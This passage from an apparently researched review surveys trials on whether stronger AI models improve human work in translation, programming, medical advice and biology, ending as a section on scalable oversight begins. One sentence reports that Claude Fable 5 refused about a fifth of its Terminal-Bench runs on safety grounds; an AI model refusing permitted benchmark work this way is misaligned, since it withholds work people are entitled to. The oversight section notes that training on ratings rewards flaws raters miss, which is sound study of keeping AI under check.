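Merali favours the explanation that people can improve only work slightly better than their own, and pull much better work back towards their own level. This fits the pattern of grades well. In the earlier formula, these users would have a low *q1* because they spoil good answers. If so, people who are good at the task without help should preserve more of a strong model's quality than people who are not, but the paper does not compare the two groups. The trial also did not ask participants to choose between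 a strong answer and a weak one, which would have tested directly whether they could tell the difference.

Participants may also have rewritten the model's text, even if this made it worse, because they feared that graders would penalise writing that looked machine-written. Submissions graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and the paper lists "evidence of bot usage" among the usual reasons for such grades.

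The trial's website monitored how people used their models. Researchers could therefore look for participants who received an excellent answer and compare that answer with the one they submitted. This would show whether people failed to get good answers, failed to recognise them or chose to change them.

### Why translators' grades rose

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
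| Tasks with a model | 1,392 | 316 |
| Tasks without a model | 108 | 161 |
| Average time per task without a model | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Grade needed for the bonus | 6 | 5 |
| Time per tenfold compute | −9% | −6%, not significant |
| Assisted grade per tenfold compute | +0.25 | −0.03 on tasks without tools, not significant |
| Model-alone grade per tenfold compute | not reported | +0.51 on tasks without tools |

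Some of the contrast may be noise. The translators' gain of 0.25 points per tenfold increase in compute is just inside the second trial's confidence interval, so grades in that trial could have risen at a similar rate undetected.

The translators may also have done worse with their models than the models would have done alone. Without grades for the models' own translations, we can't tell whether a translator using the best model improved its output or made it worse. The assisted grade could rise by 0.25 points while the model-alone grade rises twice as fast.

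If the difference is real, the nature of the work may plausibly explain it. A translator knows exactly what to ask for, gets a complete translation and can check it against the original sentence by sentence, whereas a manager who wants a memo on steel suppliers has to decide what it should contain and has no original to compare it with. Translators also rated their skill with AI tools for their work at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.56 in the second trial. Their bonus began at 6 instead of 5, which gave them a reason to keep improving work that was already good.

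Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving consultants a finished draft from each model instead of a chat window. If grades then rose with the model's capability, the main problem would have been getting good answers out of the model. If grades stayed flat, the problem would be how people use good answers.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) comes close to this design. Novices wrote audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, by editing AI drafts of two quality levels. The better drafts cut completion time by more than half compared with writing from scratch, while the poorer ones cut it only slightly. Editors also deleted and rewrote much less of the better drafts, though they sometimes missed subtle errors or stuck too closely to the draft's wording.

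Trials in law suggest that better models can raise the quality of longer professional writing too. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a later trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested two newer systems with 127 law students: OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons step by step before it answers, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), both systems substantially improved quality on four of six assignments, and students still worked faster with them.

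These results suggest that more capable models help more, but the evidence is indirect. No student was randomly assigned to GPT-4 rather than o1-preview, and the assignments may have differed in how much room they left for improvement. Vincent AI also differs from GPT-4 in its access to legal sources, so its results can't be attributed only to a more capable model.

### Registration and follow-up

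No one appears to have independently replicated either thirteen-model trial. The closest thing to a follow-up is a trial that Merali registered in May 2025 as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali planned to test sixteen models with 250 people in five professions: the three in the second trial, plus solicitors and software engineers. Each person would first do a task to measure their ability, then three more with a model. The registry entry lists no results, and the December 2025 paper covers neither solicitors nor software engineers.

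It is unclear how that plan relates to the published trial. The December paper cites the 2024 registration as its own, but that registration describes only translators. The detailed analysis plans for both registrations are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the comparison between assisted and model-alone grades, or the split between tasks with and without tools, was planned before the data came in.

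The 2025 registration includes an analysis of how the effect of compute on grades varies with participants' ability. This could test the idea that users lower a strong model's work to their own level. If they do, the most able participants should lose the least of its quality. Merali also plans a standing panel of professionals to repeat standard tasks whenever a major model comes out, which would show whether assisted grades stay near 4.35 as people gain experience with better models.

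## Programming: benchmark scores and finished work

Programming is easier to study than most professional work, because automated tests check much of the output and public websites record what programmers finish. The results still conflict. In an early trial, some better models saved programmers time, but in the largest study of model upgrades, programmers finished no more work than before. One AI company reports a 45-fold rise in the code each of its engineers contributes.

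### A trial with seven early models

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers one of seven language models or no model. The programmers, four-fifths of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. They could not search the web, so the human baseline is a programmer working from memory. Three models suggested code as the programmer typed, and four answered questions in a chat window. All seven are now several generations old.

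People without a model took 400 seconds per task. With CodeLlama-7b, the smallest model, they took 10 seconds longer, effectively no difference. The larger CodeLlama-34b saved 64 seconds, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 saved 78 and its GPT-4o saved 60, though only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This fits the idea that a model doesn't help below some threshold of capability.

Above that threshold, benchmark scores did not predict time saved well. In the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o users were no faster than GPT-3.5 users, although the researchers added GPT-4o later and did not assign people to it at random.

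Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful beyond some point. That may be true, but the interval for GPT-3.5 is so wide that the second gain could have been as large as the first. HumanEval also poorly matched the help people needed. Its problems are algorithmic puzzles, and on tasks of that kind people with a model took 11.4% longer than people without one. They saved time on the other tasks, taking 26.3% less when manipulating data and 17.1% less when editing existing code.

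No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed, probably because the session was too short. Participants finished 3.6 tasks on average, so saving 78 seconds on each would free less than five minutes, too little to finish another task.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment, because users lost the model for reasons unrelated to their work. Most switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

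Hua measured finished work by counting pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Merging a pull request makes the change part of the project. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can record which model helped write a change. Hua used these records to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

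The analysis used difference-in-differences, which measures how much one group's outcome changes after its circumstances change, then subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. The difference is the effect of the new circumstances if the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

By this method, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out, when nobody had access either. That difference should have been zero, but the estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger in size than the main result, so an effect of one or two points would be hard to tell from noise.

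The group with access to Fable 5 did not always use it. The model appeared in 82% of the group's requests during the first three days but 27% after access returned, when Anthropic at first limited how much subscribers could use it. Adjusted for this partial use, the estimated effect on a request that used Fable 5 was +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points from the week before the switch to the week after (range −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more requests merged per week than developers who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). The newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. These estimates are more precise than the one from the suspension, but the developers chose whether to switch.

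On seven days in July and August, developers merged requests that named Opus 4.8 more often than requests that named Fable 5, by 2.6 points. Among requests by the same developer to the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. Most of the apparent advantage of Opus 4.8 therefore came from which developers used it and on which projects.

Nobody in Hua's study deliberately worked without a model, so the study measures how assisted performance changes from one model to another but cannot measure uplift over working alone.

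### How much room the merge rate had

The main objection to Hua's study is that the merge rate could hardly have risen. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging about 95% of their requests, and 84% of developers had merged all of theirs. In a sample of 2,019 requests from the suspension analysis, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly means that a developer was satisfied with their own request. A better model could have raised the rate by at most about five points, and probably by less, because people abandon some changes for reasons unrelated to the code.

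The result from the suspension is fairly weak evidence. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users left about 7% of their requests unmerged. The upper end of the confidence interval, 4.3 points, is more than half of that 7%, so Fable 5 could have prevented most of the remaining failures without the study detecting it. The upgrades are stronger evidence. After subtracting the change among developers who did not switch, the interval runs from −3.1 to +0.9 points, which rules out a gain of more than about a fifth of the room for improvement.

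Hua answers the objection with several measures that had more room to change. One is the share of requests merged within an hour, which was about 75% and did not rise either. But the hour starts when the developer opens the request, after the code is written, so if a better model halved the time needed to write a change, this measure would not show it.

Automated checks give a better answer, since their results don't depend on whether the author was satisfied. GitHub can run tests on each pull request, and 19% of the requests with checks failed at least one, which left plenty of room for improvement. After the upgrades, this share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). This is good evidence that the newer models did not make the submitted code much more likely to pass its tests.

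The number of requests merged per week has no upper limit, and it should rise if developers use the time they save to do more. However, Hua's estimate is too imprecise to detect small gains. If task time falls by 8% a year, as Merali's second trial suggests, an upgrade two months after the previous one would raise weekly output by only 1–2%. Hua's interval extends to +10.2%, so the two results are compatible.

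Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. The evidence is indirect but plausible. After the upgrades, request descriptions did not get longer, mention more files, or announce new features more often. Hua also cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. If this explanation is right, the newer models had little room to improve results on the tasks people delegated, even though there was room for improvement in programming as a whole. A week may also be too short for developers to learn what else they can hand over.

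The step up in capability may also have been smaller than the 10.8 points suggest. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and by only 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The Terminal-Bench lead was small largely because Fable 5 refused about a fifth of its runs on safety grounds, and Opus 4.8 took those over.

Finally, Hua could see only part of what these developers did. During the suspension, about 7% of their requests carried a line crediting Claude. The others may have come from other companies' agents or from no agent, so some developers may have replaced Fable 5 with an equally good model. With every request included, the estimated effect of access was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). The developers also didn't open fewer requests during the suspension. They averaged 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2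 afterwards.

### Earlier evidence from Copilot

The study most directly at odds with Hua's examined a much older model. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, studied the effects of GitHub Copilot's launch in October 2021. Copilot supported Python but not R. The model behind it could handle both, but GitHub left R out for business reasons, so R projects are a useful comparison group. The researchers matched 1,187 Python packages with 1,187 R packages that had been similarly active.

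After the launch, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 28–40% in the Python packages relative to the R ones, and it rose further after Copilot received a better model in June 2022. Most of the increase was in maintenance and small improvements, with much less in new features, and the better model widened this difference. The researchers argue that existing code shows what a fix should look like, whereas a new feature requires someone to decide what to build.

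This is evidence that a better model increased activity, but it isolates the model's effect less well than Hua's suspension does. The study followed projects, so some of the growth could have come from new contributors. More people may also have adopted Copilot during 2022, or become better at using it, which would raise commits after June even without an upgrade. Developers can also raise the commit count by splitting the same work into more commits.

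### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR's two trials, whose recruitment problems came up earlier, measured time instead of output. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet on tasks where AI was allowed, and could still use search engines on the rest.

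The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues found several likely causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that the models had little to add, and the developers slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines, with unwritten conventions that were unavailable to the models.

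When agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on some of these projects, they could often write the core of a change correctly. But they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. SWE-Bench Pro would count such a change as a success if it passed the tests from the original fix, although the developer would still have to finish it.

The size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, shows that "19% slower" and "24% more hours" describe the same 246 tasks. The 19% figure averages proportional changes, so a short task counts as much as a long one, while the 24% figure is based on total hours, so long tasks count for more. With a method better suited to a sample of only 16 developers, the interval for the 19% figure runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect.

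The second trial suggests the opposite, that AI saved time, but its estimate is imprecise. METR estimates that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Besides the tasks that people held back, some developers did not finish every task they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, working without AI would look faster than it was. Recorded times also became less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

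In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. This supports the view that help grows with capability, but developers' tools and experience also changed between the trials. Developers had moved from editors with built-in suggestions to agents that carry out whole tasks, and they had months more practice. A better model probably made the agents worth using, but the trials cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of the new tools and added practice.

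### Code per engineer at Anthropic

The largest reported change comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November repeated both figures.

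According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The rise from eight to 45 may reflect better models and more agents per engineer. It may also reflect a different way of counting, since the filing does not define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

The figures measure volume, which can grow much faster than useful work. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they finished more slowly. The figures also have no comparison group, and the company's size, products and methods changed between 2024 and 2026, along with its models.

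Still, a 45-fold increase is hard to explain by longer code alone. The Decoder reports that Anthropic judged Claude's code to be somewhat worse than its staff's in late 2025 and about as good by the time of the company's 2026 report. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so much of the new code may be useful work that the company would otherwise not have done.

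### Why the results differ

| Source | What changed | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 | Time per short task | 8.3% faster, not significant |
| Hua | Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Requests merged within a week | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Hua | Older to newer Claude models | Requests merged per week | +2.4%, not significant |
| Yeverechyahu and colleagues | No Copilot to Copilot | Commits per project | +28–40% |
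| Becker and colleagues | No AI to early-2025 AI | Time per task | 19% slower |
| METR, returning developers | No AI to late-2025 AI | Time per task | 18% less time, not significant |
| Anthropic, reported by Montoro | 2024 to late 2026 | Code per engineer per day | More than 45 times |

The results disagree partly because Hua compared models released weeks or months apart, while Anthropic's figures cover nearly two years in which its engineers went from writing code to directing agents. Many small gains could add up to a large one even if no single upgrade had a detectable effect. Unlike Anthropic's engineers, Hua's Fable 5 users had probably made the biggest change in how they worked before the study began, since they were already opening almost five requests a day.

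The choice of measure matters as much. In a hypothetical example, a developer opens 20 small requests a week and merges 19. Each takes 30 minutes to specify and check with the older model, and 20 minutes with a better one. The developer saves 200 minutes a week, but the merge rate stays at 95%. If only 20 such requests are needed, the weekly count stays the same too. A time trial would show a gain of a third, and Hua's main measures would show none. If the developer used the spare time to have agents write thousands of lines of new tests, a count of lines of code would rise sharply whether or not anyone needed the tests.

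The choice of tasks can also hide or exaggerate gains. Hua's developers seem to have kept delegating the kind of work that the older model already did successfully. METR's first group worked on projects they knew better than any model could. One developer in METR's second trial avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A company's output would include such tasks even though the trial left them out, and they could account for much of the benefit of a strong model.

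These studies are therefore compatible with a real but uneven gain. Newer models probably save experienced programmers time and let them take on work they would have skipped, but a higher benchmark score does not reliably mean they finish more of their existing work. Hua's result is good evidence that not every upgrade produces a visible jump in merged requests, but only weak evidence that the upgrades were useless.

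METR is considering two designs that could reduce the uncertainty. One gives every developer the same fixed tasks, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. The other assigns each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none, which also prevents selection by task but would drive away even more of the people who refuse to work without AI. Assigning developers to an older or a newer model, as in the thirteen-model trials, would largely avoid losing those people.

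## Answering questions: how much of a better model reaches the user

Counting finished work can show that a better model did not help, but not at which step its advantage was lost. This is easier to trace with questions that have known answers, because researchers can compare the model's answers when it works alone, its replies to the user and the user's final answers.

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, compared four models from before ChatGPT. They asked 342 crowd workers to answer multiple-choice questions, half of them with one of the models and half alone. Users of the best model, a large version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, were right 69% of the time. Users of a large GPT-3 without that training were right 48% of the time, and users of a much smaller GPT-3 with it were right 52% of the time. How easily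 people can question a model may matter more than its size. One user of the model without instruction training got around the problem by typing "cancer is caused by" and letting the model finish the sentence, instead of asking what causes cancer.

The small GPT-3 was the worst of the four models at answering nutrition questions alone, but it tied for best as a helper. The comparison covers only six questions, so this result could easily be due to chance.

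### Searching a long manual

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) varied model size more systematically. Its assistant answered questions about a 406-page flight manual. It searched the manual for the five passages closest in meaning to the user's request, and a language model wrote an answer from them. The model was one of three from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The 112 participants, 37 or 38 for each model, answered nine questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. They could also read the manual themselves.

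At every model size, people with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone (p < 0.001). Users of the 8-billion-parameter model were also more accurate than users of the 3-billion one (p < 0.001), but the difference between users of the 8-billion and 70-billion models was not significant (p = 0.35). Froma and colleagues conclude that working with a person closed the gap between the two larger models. The paper plots the accuracy scores but does not list them.

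This does not show uplift or complementarity, because everyone had the assistant and no group used only the manual. People may have beaten the assistant partly by reading the manual, which they used for about a third of their answers, usually together with the assistant. The assistant alone also got only one attempt at each question, in its original wording. Participants usually started by pasting in that wording, but if that failed they could split the question up or give the assistant a passage they had found.

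The 70-billion-parameter model may have shown no clear advantage because all three models relied on the same search tool. When the tool missed the right passage, the largest model had no better information than the others. It could do better only at interpreting the passages, and an 8-billion-parameter model may already do that well enough for most of the nine questions. With so few questions, the study could also have missed a modest advantage.

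Neither a person nor a bigger model fixed every error. One question asked how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The right answer was the time for a half circle, but the assistant often gave the time for a full one, and participants often copied it even when "360 degrees" appeared in the text in front of them.

Users also had trouble telling which model was better. They rated the 3-billion-parameter model about as highly as the 70-billion one on most questions about usability and satisfaction, even though their answers were less accurate with it. Someone choosing between the two from experience might well pick the smaller model and not notice the extra mistakes.

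### How much of an upgrade comes from better prompts

If people must learn how to question a new model, some of the gain from an upgrade will depend on how well they learn. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with models that make images from written prompts. In the first experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. In the second, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. The researchers randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts and saw the image after each one.

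In both experiments, people with DALL-E 3 made better images and wrote prompts about 24% longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the prompts written for each model on the other one. If Q(model, prompts) is the average quality of the images, the total gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

Model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

Prompt effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

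The model effect is what people would gain if they kept writing prompts as they did for DALL-E 2, and the prompt effect is what they gain by changing their prompts. The table shows quality relative to DALL-E 2 with the prompts its own users wrote. The two tasks use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Prompts written for | Model that made the image | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
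|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020, not significant | +0.0125, not significant |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.8075 |

In the picture-copying task, the model effect accounted for 51% of the gain and the prompt effect for 48%. (These don't add up to 100% because the researchers estimated them separately.) In the logo task, the model effect accounted for 93% and the prompt effect for 7%, but that 7% was not significantly different from zero.

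The 48% depends on the order of the calculation. If the prompts had changed first and the model second, the prompts would account for only 0.0020 of the 0.0164, or 12%, because better prompts helped very little until a better model could use the extra detail. The 48% therefore measures how much of the gain people would lose if they upgraded the model but kept writing the same prompts. It is also imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval for the prompt effect from about 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small fraction of the total gain to most of it.

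The logo result has a different weakness. An AI model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged which of two logos better suited the brief. When the researchers tried human judges, the judges often disagreed with one another. If users changed their prompts to get logos they liked better, a judge with different tastes might not rate those logos higher.

A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge before the image model received them. For people copying a picture, this removed 58% of the benefit of the upgrade, apparently because GPT-4 added details that were not in the target. The rewriting made no significant difference to the logos. A feature meant to save users effort can therefore keep them from getting the full benefit of a better model.

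### Medical advice that did not reach the public

A trial of medical advice shows the most striking loss of capability between model and user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about health problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

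The researchers randomly assigned people to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's, so the human baseline is a member of the public with internet access. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
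|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Person names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | at most about 48% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Person chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

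The control group's figures are inferred from other results in the paper. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts the upper limit on its rate at about 48%. On the choice of action, the test statistics imply that each group with a model was within about two percentage points of the control group, and the average across all four groups was 43%.

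Uplift was therefore negative for naming conditions and close to zero for choosing an action. Better models did not help users more. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but users of the two models did about equally well. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

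Some of the loss happened before the models answered. They had the full scenario when the researchers tested them alone, but in conversation they had only what the user typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

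More of the loss happened after the models had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so users did barely better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

The formula from earlier, *T* = *a*·*q1* + (1 − *a*)·*q0*, helps to compare the two losses. When users write their own questions, *a* should be the share of conversations in which the model gives a right answer, about 69% here, instead of the 95% that the models achieved alone. Since users named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, *q1* was at most about 50%. If every user had supplied the full scenario, raising *a* to 95%, and still adopted right answers at the same rate, they would have named a relevant condition at most about half the time. That is roughly as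 often as the control group did, so better questions alone would probably not have made these models more useful than a search engine.

The trial may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that gave a long list had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. The gap was smaller for the choice of action, which does not have this problem. GPT-4o and Command R+ clearly did better alone than with users, but for Llama 3 the difference was not significant. Participants also received a flat £2.25 and were not really ill, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would.

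All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Medical exams are a poor test of this, because models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20%. Simulated patients were not a much better test. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and it did well on different scenarios.

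This is also a reason for caution about *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tested 20 newer assistants with simulated users. In its medical consultations, all 20 covered more of the necessary questions with an informed, forthcoming user than with a reserved novice in a hurry. The result fits what Bean and colleagues saw in their transcripts and suggests that newer models still depend on what the user volunteers, but it can't show how large the difference would be for real patients.

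People with medical training can gain a great deal from a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Their training probably helped them judge the model's suggestions. But their cases also left more room for improvement than those of Bean and colleagues, who chose common conditions that many people could recognise or look up. One of the students' cases was a rare disease that nobody in the control group diagnosed correctly.

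### Novices and hard biology questions

People with little relevant training can also gain a lot if the questions are hard enough. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of biology novices. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, did longer coding tasks, and most did only one. Participants could use the internet when working without AI, and could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when working with it. The study compared having models with having none, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a better one.

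After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

With models, the novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one, they got 41%, compared with 31% for experts and 10% for novices without models. On another, they got 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without models. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices had ample time, which may account for some of their lead.

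Even so, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, experts 33% and models alone 49%. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research, novices with models scored 42% and models alone 61%. On the test where novices scored 41%, models alone also averaged 41%.

The novices did beat the models on very hard questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. They scored 28%, while the models alone averaged 11% and the best one scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early. Participants could also compare several models and use a tool that searched the web and wrote reports.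 The result is therefore weak evidence that the novices contributed knowledge or judgement of their own.

On one longer task, models made no clear difference, with participants scoring 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone was given the research paper the task was built around, so the control group already had the most useful information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others.

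It is unclear at what point the novices failed to use the models' better answers. Most novices (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some novices rejected correct answers, although those who deferred more may also have differed in other ways. The multiple-choice results come from only ten people, so another ten could have done noticeably better or worse.

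### When capability gets through

A better model seems to help most reliably when the task contains everything the model needs. The logo briefs included all the necessary details, and DALL-E 3 made much better logos than DALL-E 2, even from prompts written for the older model. Merali's translators could also give the model everything it needed by pasting in the whole text. But in the medical trial, users had to work out which symptoms mattered before the model could use them.

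People copying a picture also had to put important details into words, yet they got a good share of the upgrade's benefit, probably because they had feedback. They saw each image next to its target and could correct the next prompt, whereas nobody told participants in the medical trial that they had left out the crucial symptom. Without such feedback, people may keep asking a better model the same incomplete questions.

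Users must also be able to recognise a good answer. Medical students can judge a suggested diagnosis better than most of the public, and people searching the flight manual could check an answer against the source. Novices facing a hard biology question had little to check an answer against except the internet and other models.

Finally, the user must have something to gain. For someone looking up a common illness, a language model adds little to a search engine, and a larger model adds little to an assistant that is limited by its search tool.

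These explanations come mostly from comparing studies with different people, tasks and models. The image experiments are the strongest evidence because they used the same interface and the same two models for both tasks. However, they did not involve answering questions. A direct test would give members of the public the same medical scenarios and vary only one thing, such as whether the model receives the full scenario automatically.

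Developers can also reduce the loss by training models to ask for what is missing. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), 76 people worked with a model trained to ask clarifying questions and with its untrained version. Results with the trained model matched the reference images and descriptions more closely, even after adjustment for the number of questions. Users replied to the trained model fewer times but wrote more. A benchmark that gives the model a complete question cannot measure this ability, so two models with the same score may differ considerably in how much they help.

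## Helping people judge answers

In the medical trial, people were often shown a right answer but did not adopt it. A model can also help people decide whether an answer is right. This particularly interests AI developers because they train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so training rewards flaws that raters miss. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let people supervise models reliably, even on tasks the models do better.

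Judging answers is a special case because a more capable model can make it both easier and harder. The model can write better *critiques*, which are comments that point out flaws in an answer, but the flaws in its own answers are harder to see. Whether people become better judges depends on which effect grows faster.

### Why finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding it

Solving a sudoku requires filling in the whole grid correctly, but one repeated number in a row proves a solution wrong. A model might therefore help people judge answers that neither it nor they could have written.

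*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) supports this with a test of eight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but the far stronger GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. Across the eight models, correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. High agreement is weaker evidence if nearly all the critiques deserved the same verdict, since a model could then do well without examining them.

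A weak critic can also improve a stronger model's work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model's score rose from 71.67% to 75% when it revised its answers using a weaker model's critiques. But when a strong model had 16 attempts at each question, it scored slightly lower with the worst critiques than with none. Neither paper involved people, who may be worse than a model at telling a good critique from a bad one.

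### Do critiques improve faster than flaws become subtle?

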